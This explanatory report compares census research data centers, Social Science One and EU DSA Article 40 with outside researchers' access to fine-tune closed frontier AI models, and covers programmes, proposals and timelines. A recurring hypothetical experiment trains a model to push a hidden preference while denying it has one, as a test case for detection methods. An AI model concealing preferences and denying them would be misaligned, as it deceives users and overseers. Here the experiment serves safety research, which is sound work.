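# What research data centers and platform data-access rules show about giving researchers training access to frontier AI models

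## What are these access regimes, and why compare them with access to AI models?

A research access regime is a set of rules under which an organisation lets outsiders study something it does not publish. Statistical agencies have run such regimes for decades. Social media platforms adopted them later, first by agreement and then because European law required it. Researchers are asking developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, for similar access so that they can retrain those models and study the result.

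In each case, an organisation (the provider) holds something that research in the public interest needs, but releasing it outright could cause harm. The problem is hard because the provider may also have its own reasons to refuse, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a refusal protects the public or the provider.

Data providers have given several reasons for restricting access. The US Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) says that disclosing the bureau's confidential records is illegal, and that people are less likely to give answers they think might leak. King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, name consumer privacy, trade secrets, proprietary content and political sensitivities among companies' reasons. They argue that, as a result, social scientists have more data than ever but a smaller share of the data that exists. More recently,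 platforms have been closing off data to stop rival AI developers from training on it without permission, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025).

### The census research data centers

Statistical agencies publish summary figures, such as the average wage in a county. They compute these figures from microdata, the records about single people, households or firms. Economists need the microdata to follow one factory across twenty years or match workers to their employers. Removing the names does not make these records safe to release, because anyone in the trade would recognise a county's one large steel mill from the size of its payroll.

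The Census Bureau set up its Center for Economic Studies in 1982 to link its business records over time and make them available to researchers, according to the Bureau's *About Center for Economic Studies*. At first, researchers could use the files only at the Bureau's headquarters near Washington, according to Penn State's *Expanding Access to Census Data*, a record of the grant that paid for a pilot center in the Bureau's Boston regional office. The pilot center opened in January 1994. Slides by Gray (2020), one of the grant's investigators, show that six more locations opened between 1998 and 2004, eight in the next ten years and fifteen from 2015 to 2020. Health agencies added their data, other federal agencies joined them, and the Census centers became the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs). The Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* page, revised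 in February 2026, lists 37.

Researchers use the centers to reach censuses and surveys of businesses and households, files that link employers to employees, and administrative records, including tax information, which is subject to extra rules. Seven federal agencies, including the Bureau, supply data directly, according to the Bureau's list of *Partner and Collaborating Agencies*. The Census files stay on the Bureau's servers, and researchers work on them from a locked room with no internet, at a terminal without a hard drive. Officials review every result before releasing it. Some projects now qualify for remote access, but newcomers should plan on working in the room, according to the Bureau's guide to its *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*.

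Researchers have no right to this access. The law lets the Census Bureau swear in outsiders to assist its own work, so a project that uses Census records has to offer some benefit to the Bureau's programs. The Bureau treats that benefit as real. Each record results from many decisions about definitions, coding and editing, and their consequences become clear only when someone puts the data to serious use.

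### Social Science One

Facebook had no comparable law to work under. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's quiz app. In April Facebook announced that it would make data available for academic research while protecting users' privacy. Campus Technology's *Independent Research Commission Makes Facebook Data Available for Academic Study* (2018) placed the initiative "in the wake of" the scandal. The timing was odd because the scandal had begun with an academic, but this was also when Facebook had most to gain from outside scrutiny that people would believe.

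The initiative produced Social Science One, co-chaired by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford. It was designed to resolve what King and Persily call a standoff. A company may give a researcher full access to its data and inner workings, or let the researcher publish without its approval, but it will not do both for the same person. Employees and consultants get the access, and outside academics, who are free to publish, get little. King and Persily put a commission of senior scholars between the two sides. The commission could see the company's secrets and had the final say over which independent researchers received data.

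Facebook gave up any right to approve the papers, and charitable foundations paid for the research. Social Science One said in its launch post that the first dataset would cover web links shared on Facebook, to let researchers measure how much misinformation circulated there and what effect it had. The arrangement depended on Facebook's consent, since no authority had ordered the company to sign the agreements.

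### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", which range from illegal content to harm to elections, children and mental health. The DSA places its strictest obligations, including this one, on services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the European Commission has designated. Before the DSA, such research depended on what platforms volunteered, and *FAQs* (2025), from the Commission's European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, describes the possibilities as limited.

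Two paragraphs of the article matter here, and they work differently. Paragraph 12 covers data that is already publicly accessible on the service, such as public posts. Researchers request it directly from the platform. They need not belong to a university, and people at non-profit bodies qualify if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. *Article 40 DSA*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that a regulator cannot make this request on a researcher's behalf.

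Paragraph 4 covers data that the public cannot see, which the regulator requests from the platform for the researcher. The researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA in each member state. Applicants must meet the conditions for public data, show that they are affiliated with a research organisation, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The Coordinator in the country where the platform is established decides. If it approves, the applicant becomes a vetted researcher for that one project, and the Coordinator sends the platform a reasoned request, a formal demand for the data. Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025.

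The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure and gives examples of the data such demands can cover. These include the content that individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations, the results of tests on new features before launch, and the changelogs of content moderation systems. Much of this data is mainly about how a company's system behaves rather than who its users are, so paragraph 4 is closer than the census centers to the questions people ask about AI models. Whether Article 40 applies to AI services such as ChatGPT depends on whether the Commission designates them, and in which category.

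| | US research data centers | Social Science One | DSA Article 40(12) | DSA Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal statute (Title 13 of the US Code for Census data, other laws for other agencies' data) | Voluntary agreement with Facebook | EU regulation that binds designated services | The same regulation, with procedures in a 2025 delegated act |
| Gatekeeper | The Census Bureau and any other agency whose data the project uses | A commission of senior academics | The platform | The Digital Services Coordinator where the platform is established |
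| What researchers access | Microdata on people, households and firms | Facebook datasets, beginning with shared web links | Data already public on the service | Non-public data relevant to systemic risks |
| Where the work happens | Secure rooms connected to agency servers; remotely for some projects | Remotely, on a system that Facebook runs | Through an interface or content library that the platform offers | Wherever the regulator specifies: on the researcher's own systems or in a secure environment |
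| Who checks results | Agency officials, before anything leaves | No company approval before publication | No routine check in the regulation | No routine check; the regulator can attach conditions to access |

The two regimes are strict at different stages. The Census Bureau can reject any applicant and examines all output. Under Article 40(4), the platform does not choose the researchers and the rules set up no standing review of their findings, so most of the protection has to come from the conditions the regulator sets at the start.

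### What a researcher would want from a closed model

The AI model behind a chatbot consists of weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and retrain it without asking permission. Most frontier models are closed, meaning that the developer does not release the weights and lets people use the model only through an app or a programming interface. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, which changes its weights and therefore its behaviour. Training access is permission for an outside researcher to fine-tune a closed model. The researcher does not need to see the weights, because the developer can accept a file of examples, run the training on its own machines and let the researcher question the resulting model.

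Much safety research only requires asking a model questions. But suppose a team has devised a test for hidden preferences in a model and wants to know whether the test works. If they run it on an ordinary model and find nothing, either the model has no hidden preference or the test missed it. They can't tell which, because nobody knows whether the model has a hidden preference to begin with.

Training solves this problem. The team writes a few thousand short conversations in which the assistant steers people towards tea whenever drinks come up, but says it has no favourite when asked. They fine-tune the model on these conversations. Then they give colleagues both the original and the fine-tuned model, without saying which is which or what the preference is, and see whether the test identifies the fine-tuned one. The preference is harmless, and the team knows it is there because they trained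 it in. They can also weaken it or hide it among other habits to find the point at which the test fails.

Anyone can run this experiment on a model whose weights are public. Only people who can train a closed frontier model can find out whether the test also works on that model, and for now those people usually work for the developer.

The older regimes are relevant because they support a similar kind of work. A census researcher writes a program, runs it on records they cannot copy, and receives a result that someone has checked. A researcher with training access would write a set of examples, submit it to train a model whose weights they cannot copy, and then query the resulting model. Both want to do work that requires using the protected records or weights, but neither needs to own them.

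### The Five Safes

People who look after confidential data have a common way of taking such arrangements apart. It goes by the name of the Five Safes, and it came out of the UK Office for National Statistics in 2003 as a description of that office's secure research facility. Ritchie, in *The 'Five Safes'*, puts each part as a question:

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- Safe people: can the researchers be trusted to use it properly?
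- Safe settings: does the facility limit unauthorised use?
- Safe data: is there a risk of disclosure in the data itself?
- Safe outputs: do the results give anything confidential away?

The question about the data was added only in 2007, when users wanted to apply the scheme to records with some identifying details removed. *Five Safes*, by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, presents the full version as a tool for designing access systems.

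"Safe" here is a matter of degree. A custodian can relax one control if it tightens another, as long as the combination is acceptable. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) gives rough ratings of how much control an agency keeps under different arrangements. For a physical research center, it rates control over the setting as very high, control over people, projects and outputs as high, and control over the data as low. The records can stay detailed because the other controls are strict. A public file is nearly the reverse. The agency has hardly any say over who downloads the file or why, so it has to make the contents safe before release.

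Ritchie is clear that the scheme organises a decision but does not make it, and it does not set how much risk an agency should accept. *Not fit for Purpose* (2020) is more critical, objecting that custodians have often released data they wrongly believed to be safe and that nothing in the framework prevents this. Still, the scheme carries over to AI models fairly well as a checklist of what someone has to decide.

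The tea experiment would easily pass the project question, since no one would object to a model that likes tea. A study of how few examples it takes to remove a model's refusals would be harder to approve, and a reviewer might ask why the researcher could not use a model with public weights. The Census Bureau similarly requires applicants to show that public data cannot answer their research question. The question about people covers competence and good faith, and for model access it would also have to cover ties to rival developers. For settings, the main requirement is that the weights stay on machines the provider controls, with a log of each training run and of what the researcher asked the model afterwards.

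Safe data is harder to apply to AI models. For census records, it concerns how much a file reveals about identifiable people. A model may reveal this too, but Bailie and Gong mention large language models as an extreme case of information whose subjects are hard to specify. For a frontier model, the more pressing question is what it can do. Where a research data center would offer a less detailed file, an AI provider could offer an older or smaller model, or one that had never learned some dangerous subject.

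The outputs that leave a census center are mostly estimates from statistical models, which an official can read through and approve. The tea experiment would produce a paper, but also the training conversations, transcripts of the tests and a new version of the model. Someone has to decide which of these the researcher may keep, who else may use the retrained model, and when the provider deletes it.

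## What access do outside researchers have to frontier models today?

As of December 2026, any paying customer can query the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but hardly anyone outside those companies can train them. Over the year, OpenAI and Anthropic reduced the number of ways to do so, while Google increased it.

### The ladder of access

People often describe access to a model as a series of levels. At the lowest level, researchers type a question and read the reply. At the next, they also see probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. For example, both models from the tea experiment might answer "coffee" when a researcher asks them to suggest a drink. If "tea" had a 5 percent chance in the original model and a 40 percent chance in the fine-tuned version, the researcher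 could see a difference in the probabilities that doesn't appear in the replies.

The next level of access is commercial fine-tuning, in which customers can use only the methods the company has built into the service, mostly for businesses. A custom training run goes further because the developer's engineers carry out a design that the service does not offer. For instance, they might train the model on ordinary documents before it has learned to act as an assistant.

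The next level up is inspecting the model's internals, mainly its activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. The top level is holding the weights, which allows all of this. The order is rough, since a developer could let a visitor read activations in a locked room and still refuse to train anything for them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model | Open to paying customers | Open to paying customers | Open to paying customers |
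| Output probabilities (as of 2025) | The likeliest few tokens, for some models | None | The likeliest few tokens, for some models |
| Commercial fine-tuning | Recently active customers only, until 6 January 2027 | Apparently none since September 2026 | Several Gemini 3 models |
| Custom training runs | No published programme for researchers | No published programme for researchers | No published programme for researchers |
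| Internals and weights | Separate open-weight models only | None | Separate open-weight models only |

In some subjects, developers limit even what outsiders can ask a model. Anthropic blocks professional biology and drug-development queries on its Claude Fable models, so biologists and chemists have to use its Opus models. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, selected institutions can get a less restricted service after the company reviews their governance and biosafety controls. Google limits a version of Gemini 4 for defensive cybersecurity to approved users. So developers already vet outsiders and give some of them models that refuse less than the public versions do, which is different from letting them change the models.

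### Who can still fine-tune a closed model

OpenAI used to let any paying customer fine-tune some of its models. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it. In July it closed the service to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop the remaining customers from starting new training jobs.

Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base model, which it will do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six. Anyone who has published results on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 has until then to rerun experiments that critics might question, unless OpenAI agrees to sell them dedicated capacity for longer.

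Researchers can still fine-tune some OpenAI models through Microsoft, which sells them on its own cloud. In May 2026 Microsoft offered one kind of fine-tuning for o4-mini to its customers generally, and for GPT-5 in a private preview. Both models date from 2025, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.

Anthropic has offered fine-tuning only through Amazon's cloud service, AWS. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024 that customers could train in one region. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Amazon stopped accepting new training jobs for it on 10 March 2026 and retired it in that region on 10 September. Outsiders therefore seem to have no Claude model they can train, unless they have a private arrangement.

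Google, by contrast, has expanded access to fine-tuning. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, it made supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example questions and answers, generally available for three Gemini 3 models in October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. By then it had also released four Gemini 4 models, whose launch notes list many features but not tuning.

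Google Cloud customers can also train a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, or by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward function scores each one between −1 and 1, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Customers can write their own reward functions in Python and combine up to 16 of them. In August 2026, reinforcement learning was available for two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*.

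This access is enough to run a version of the tea experiment. A team could upload its conversations to Google today and save a checkpoint, a copy of the model partway through training, after each pass over the data. The earlier checkpoints would probably provide the weaker forms of the preference. The team would then know whether its test works on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it would have to guess whether the test works on Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.

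The service also restricts what the team can train. Google's method adds a small set of new parameters to the model and leaves the original ones unchanged. Supervised examples leave out the "thinking" text that the model writes before it answers. Reinforcement learning does train that text, so a study of how a model reasons about hiding its preference would need reinforcement learning and would have to use one of the two older models.

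Researchers who study model internals use models whose weights the companies have released. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) includes OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers Google's own Gemma 4. Anthropic has not released the weights of any Claude model.

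### What the research programmes give

Most of the developers' research programmes make ordinary access cheaper. OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits, which last a year and work on any of its public models. Applicants must be affiliated with a university or other research organisation, or apply as a nonprofit, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. The company decides on applications every three months. Its suggested topics include how to bring a model's objectives closer to human preferences, "such as via design or fine-tuning". But since May 2026, grant winners whose organisations had never fine-tuned an OpenAI model have been unable to spend their credits on fine-tuning.

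In a newer and far larger programme, OpenAI is giving 100,000 academics free use of its advanced models through 2027, and each can invite four colleagues, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). The programme is meant for scientists and mathematicians who want to use the models in their own fields, and it doesn't give them deeper access to the models.

Anthropic's AI for Science programme has offered up to $50,000 in credits per project since August 2026. Its terms, published in July, exclude fine-tuning and non-public models. Anthropic reserves its unreleased models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". Researchers who do red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into misbehaving, get no exemption from the usage policy, and Anthropic takes action when an account's rate of violations passes a threshold. A separate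 Anthropic programme gives credits for safety research, where red-teaming is a normal method. In 2025, Anthropic excluded non-public models from that programme too. Google has also given academics credits through its Gemini Academic Program.

Publication rights are clearest in a programme that shares data about a model's use. In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design studies of how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). A researcher wrote a question, such as what type of guidance a person was asking for. Claude answered it for each of roughly 250,000 conversations, and the researcher saw only the categories and their percentages. Anthropic could review the work for user privacy, its confidential information, accuracy, and anything that would help people break its rules. Otherwise the groups were free to publish, including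 findings that embarrassed the company.

This is the closest equivalent to a census research center at an AI developer. Anthropic altered or removed fewer than 5 percent of the categories in each study, mostly to avoid publicising ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones. But Anthropic also chose the partners, whereas Facebook let a commission of academics choose them under Social Science One.

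The pilot was slow and expensive, and one of its difficulties would probably recur with training access. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over weeks of repeated runs. The outside researchers could not, because every new dataset needed a privacy review, so they practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. People use chatbots more casually in WildChat, and some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on the Claude data. A team with a small allowance of training runs on a closed model would have to practise on an open-weight one, and could have the same problem.

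A few organisations get closer access to the models. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR, among others, have tested Anthropic's models. Developers negotiate this work case by case. Some evaluators have had no access before release, some less than a week, and some more than 20 working days. They usually look for dangerous abilities in a model that is about to be released, which leaves little room for their own research questions.

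Working with a developer does not necessarily bring deeper access either. Anthropic has funded and mentored more than 200 safety researchers as fellows since early 2025, and over 65 percent of them have published work from their fellowship. Yet Anthropic told applicants for the 2026 cohorts they would mainly use outside tools, such as open-source models and public interfaces. Given the fellows' publication rate, a lot of safety research evidently does not need a closed model's weights. But relying on outside tools means that these fellows mostly cannot check their methods by retraining Claude.

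### Proposals for structured access

Proposals for deeper access mostly build on an idea called structured access. In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane suggested that the developer keep the model on its own computers and let outsiders use it under limits that they cannot remove by modifying the model. The debate at the time was mainly about whether developers should publish their models or keep them private. The census centers work on the same principle. However, an ordinary commercial interface already meets much of this description, so the idea alone does not give researchers a higher level of access.

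In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined what access different kinds of study require. They proposed research interfaces that would offer more than commercial ones, including more flexible fine-tuning and some access to model internals. This brings structured access much closer to the data regimes, where the provider matches the depth of access to the project.

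*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who see only a model's outputs can miss failures that no one thought to prompt for. Access to the weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would change the output) lets auditors search for failures more efficiently and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that its safety training has hidden. To protect the weights, the paper suggests technical, physical and legal safeguards, including secure sites where auditors would work, similar to the locked rooms at census research data centers.

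*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) addresses another obstacle, which is that researchers who test for misuse risk losing their accounts or being sued. It proposes that companies promise not to sue over good-faith research or suspend the accounts of people doing it. Both promises have precedents in computer security. To keep companies from picking only friendly researchers, universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, much as a Digital Services Coordinator does under Article 40. The current credit programmes fall short of this proposal. OpenAI lets suspended researchers appeal, and Anthropic enforces its policy as usual.

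Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) combined several of these ideas, calling for safe harbors, stable model versions, and a structured access program with an independent mediator like Social Science One's commission. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) addressed what happens after an outsider finds a flaw. It proposed standard flaw reports and a center to pass them on to every affected developer, since the same flaw often appears in several companies' models.

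More recent work on outside evaluation also counts information and time as part of access. An evaluator who doesn't know which safeguards were switched on, or what the developer's own tests found, may misread the results. More information helps evaluators find blind spots and check the developer's claims, but sharing it may also expose design choices that a competitor could copy.

### What European law requires

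The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring such access. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with building weapons. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. Researchers cannot invoke this power themselves.

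The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details for companies. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, independent outside evaluators must test a model for systemic risks before release. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

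After release, signatories must also give an "adequate" number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and the version with the fewest safety measures. Models similar to safe ones are again exempt. Signatories can provide access through an interface, on their own premises, or on hardware they supply.

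The code includes a safe harbour of the kind Longpre and colleagues wanted. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, provided they follow rules such as leaving users' confidential data alone. The signatory can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. These terms are better than those of the credit programmes. But the company writes, publishes and applies the criteria for choosing evaluators, whereas under Article 40(4) a regulator decides who qualifies.

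The code also covers only versions of a model that the developer already has. An evaluator might be able to get access to a version that never refuses a request, but the team in the tea experiment needs one that nobody has trained yet. The code's rules on access after release do not require a developer to train it.

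## How does an application proceed, how long does it take and what does it cost?

Researchers who want confidential US business records can expect the application to take months and the project to take years. Access under Article 40(4) has been slower still, and regulators had apparently approved no applications more than ten months after the first researchers applied.

### From proposal to results at a US research data center

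Suppose an economist wants to study how American steel mills responded to twenty years of rising imports. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), the economist should first contact the administrator of the research data center where the work will happen. The administrator will probably ask for two or three pages on the research questions, datasets, methods and planned results, then judge whether the project is feasible and likely to benefit the Bureau. The proposal normally goes through several drafts at this stage. The center's executive director must also agree to host the team.

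The economist then submits the full proposal through the Standard Application Process (SAP), the single US procedure for requesting confidential data from federal statistical agencies. Before the SAP portal opened in December 2022, each of the 16 agencies had its own process. Garnier (2026) reports in *One Front Door, Years in the Making* that the portal moved to a new government site in June 2026.

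Applicants must state on the form which years of each dataset they need, how the files fit together and which equations they will estimate. A filing with OIRA, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork, estimates 770 hours for 20 applications, or 38.5 hours each. Applicants can't save much of that time by reusing a grant proposal. The Bureau warns that its reviewers look for different things than grant reviewers do and that researchers often have to revise such proposals heavily.

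The time limit for the review depends on who has to approve the request. The averages below come from the *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which manages the process for the other agencies.

| Who must approve | Limit (calendar days) | Average in 2025 | Average since December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
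| One agency | 84 | 53 | 75 |
| Two or more agencies in the SAP | 168 | 129 | 115 |
| Anyone outside the SAP, such as a state government | None | Not given | 196 |

The steel project could easily fall into the second row even if the economist asks for only one dataset. The Longitudinal Business Database, which tracks US businesses over time, needs approval from both the Census Bureau and the statistics division of the tax service, according to NCSES's *How long does it take to review an application?*

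Agencies received 317 applications in 2025 and 1,191 since the portal opened. The 2025 total was more than a quarter below the average of the previous two years, partly because four agencies paused or restricted applications. As of September 2024, agencies had approved 76 percent of applications and turned down 24 percent, according to slides from the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology (FCSM). The approval rate is high, but it appears to cover only applications that reached a decision, so it would not include people who gave up or whom an administrator talked out of applying at the first meeting.

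### What the review clock leaves out

The SAP measures processing time from when the applicant submits the form to the decision. According to NCSES, it excludes the time between a reviewer's request for changes and the applicant's resubmission. If the published averages also exclude this time, an applicant who spends six weeks rewriting a proposal waits six weeks longer than the averages indicate.

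More steps follow approval. *M-23-04* (2022), the White House budget office (OMB) memorandum that created the process, covers only the application and leaves each agency's security requirements unchanged. Outsiders still need a clearance called Special Sworn Status to handle Census records. The agency then has to onboard the researchers before they can start.

These later steps can take longer than the review. The tax service's statistics division accepts applications once a year, in June. It approved projects from its 2024 round, but a freeze on personnel work then stopped it from bringing the researchers on board, so they had no access to the data. In January 2026, about nineteen months after the researchers applied, NCSES reported that their projects were still on hold.

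Once work begins, a typical project at a center lasts three to five years. The Bureau's guidelines include a sample timetable for a five-year study of imports. The team spends the first two years linking trade records to business records, drafts its first paper in the second year, and revises that paper in the fourth year to answer the journal's referees. It also writes a report to the Bureau every year. The guidelines advise leaving at least three months at the end for the technical reports that deliver the promised benefits. The timetable does not list the Bureau's review of results before their release.

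The process is faster for researchers who have been through it before. Special Sworn Status can outlast the project it was granted for, so researchers whose status is still active can skip that step on their next project. If that project needs approval from only one agency, most of the remaining wait is the review, which averaged 53 days in 2025.

### Article 40(4), from the portal to the platform

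In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe what happened to one of the first applications under Article 40(4). Their team of three, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid political content spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to collect, and for material the public cannot see, such as posts users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

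Researchers apply through the European Commission's online portal. They can choose the Digital Services Coordinator in their own country or the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. For most large platforms, that country is Ireland, where the coordinator is Coimisiún na Meán. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers in the EU to start with their home coordinator, because the Irish regulator expects many applications. The home coordinator makes an initial assessment and forwards it to the Irish regulator, which decides.

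Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied to the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but later learned that the procedure came under Irish law and that the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion. On 19 February 2026, 114 days after they applied, the Irish regulator turned them down on five of seven points. One problem was that their proof of their university positions was in a language the regulator does not accept.

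If the regulator had approved the application, it would have sent TikTok a reasoned request specifying the data, the method of access and the start and end dates. It would also have published an overview on the portal. TikTok could then have asked for changes because it did not have the data or because sharing it would create a serious security or confidentiality problem. According to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*, TikTok's request for changes and the regulator's answer could together have taken at most 30 days.

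If the platform disagrees with the answer, it can ask for mediation. The table adds up the deadlines in the Digital Services Act and the Commission's delegated act, assuming everyone uses all the time allowed and ignoring public holidays.

| Step | Time allowed | Weeks since application |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator where the platform is based decides | 80 working days | 16 |
| The platform asks for changes | 15 days | 18 |
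| The coordinator answers | 15 days | 20 |
| The platform asks for mediation | 5 working days | 21 |
| The two sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days | 25 |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | 33 |
| The platform gives access | A date the coordinator sets | Varies |

The first deadline of 80 working days comes to 112 calendar days, compared with 84 calendar days for the American SAP.

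The full sequence takes nearly eight months, but the platform cannot force the researchers to wait through all of it. The coordinator may refuse mediation, and either side can end it early. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands. The platform also pays the whole cost of mediation, which gives it some reason not to use the process just to delay.

Other delays have no fixed limit. A coordinator that needs more time for its first decision can set a new date if it gives reasons, and the European Commission did not cap the extension. Either side can also go to court before, during or after mediation. According to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note by the Irish law firm Matheson, a platform that thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data may have to challenge the reasoned request in court as soon as it arrives. After access begins, the Irish regulator has to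 keep checking that the researchers meet the conditions and can end access if they no longer do.

### How many researchers have got through

According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, most of them for data from social media platforms. That is about seven applications a month for the whole EU, compared with 26 a month through the SAP in 2025. On 20 May, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) quoted a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access, though the process was improving.

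Nothing seems to have changed by the autumn. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a 16 September summary of a keynote on Article 40, reports that coordinators had not approved any applications under Article 40(4). Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, gave the keynote at a conference in Hamburg that month.

An article from twelve days earlier suggests otherwise, but it probably describes a pending request as if a regulator had approved it. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, wrote that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, was "already using its Article 40(4) vetted-researcher access" to find out whether Google's AI summaries were taking readers away from news sites. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* says only that the group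 sent a request to the German coordinator in October 2025. That coordinator could not have granted access itself, because Google has its EU base in Ireland.

The Commission does not appear to have published a newer count by December 2026, so a coordinator may have approved someone since September. Even so, the 80-day limit has not worked as a firm deadline. AlgorithmWatch should have had a decision around the end of February. If its request was still pending in mid-September, it had waited nearly three times the limit. Weller described coordinators going through several rounds of questions with applicants before they consider approval, which may explain part of the delay. The delegated act does not specify whether the 80-day limit is paused during those rounds.

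Results also vary for public data, which researchers request directly from the platforms under Article 40(12). The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin tracks these requests using researchers' reports. X had rejected about three quarters of the applications it received, while TikTok had approved about three quarters, according to Bruns. The sample includes only researchers who chose to report, but the gap is large enough that the chance of approval probably depends heavily on the platform.

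### Who pays

The Census Bureau does not charge researchers directly for its data. The organisations that host the centers reimburse the Bureau for the local administrator, the review of results and some related costs. They may pass these costs on by charging researchers to use the centers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* (2025).

Other agencies set their own prices. The National Center for Health Statistics charges at least $3,000 per project and may charge another $1,800 for each application for Special Sworn Status. A team of three researchers who all need that status could owe $8,400 before any site fee. The Bureau of Economic Analysis charges a flat fee for each year of access, and NCSES charges nothing for its data.

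Some projects have extra costs. If a team wants to match its own records on individuals to the Bureau's, Bureau staff must do the matching and the team pays for it. The team also buys the licence for any extra software it needs.

Most of this money comes from research grants and host institutions. The agencies also pay part of the cost, since the health center's fees often don't cover the full cost of the service. A researcher who has no grant and whose institution does not help with site fees may struggle to use data that the Census Bureau itself provides for free.

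The delegated act sets no fee for Article 40(4) applications, so the main expense for applicants is staff time. Goanta and Iamnitchi recommend treating the request as an application by the university, with one researcher in charge, and involving the university's data protection officer, security staff, data managers and lawyers from the start. A team from several universities may also need contracts that settle who is liable if data leaks. In a keynote, Weller also listed a data management plan, a data protection impact assessment and international security standards. Small organisations will find this hardest, because many of them lack such specialist staff.

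Poor applications also take up regulators' time. Goanta and Iamnitchi admit that they applied partly to test the process, before much of the official guidance existed. They now advise others against applying as a test, because incomplete applications lengthen the queue at the Irish office that handles most requests.

If the coordinator requires a secure environment, its operator has to show that researchers will have enough computing power for their project, but the delegated act does not say who pays for it. The omission would matter more for training access, where every experiment uses the developer's hardware. A developer could approve a project and still make it impossible by offering too few training runs, so the approval should state how many runs the team gets and who pays for them.

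### A timeline for training access

Suppose the tea experiment's team had applied on 5 January 2026 to fine-tune GPT-4.1, which retires on 14 January 2027, and OpenAI had followed the timing of one of these systems.

| Timing of the review | Date of the outcome | Time left before the model retires |
|---|---|---|
| SAP average for one agency in 2025 | 27 February 2026 | 10½ months |
| Article 40(4) limit for the first decision | End of April 2026 | 8½ months |
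| Article 40(4) with changes and full mediation | Around the start of September 2026 | 4½ months |

These dates leave out clearance and setup, and they hold only if the coordinator meets its deadline. Even so, the team could probably do the experiment in all three cases, since fine-tuning a model on a few thousand short conversations usually takes hours or days.

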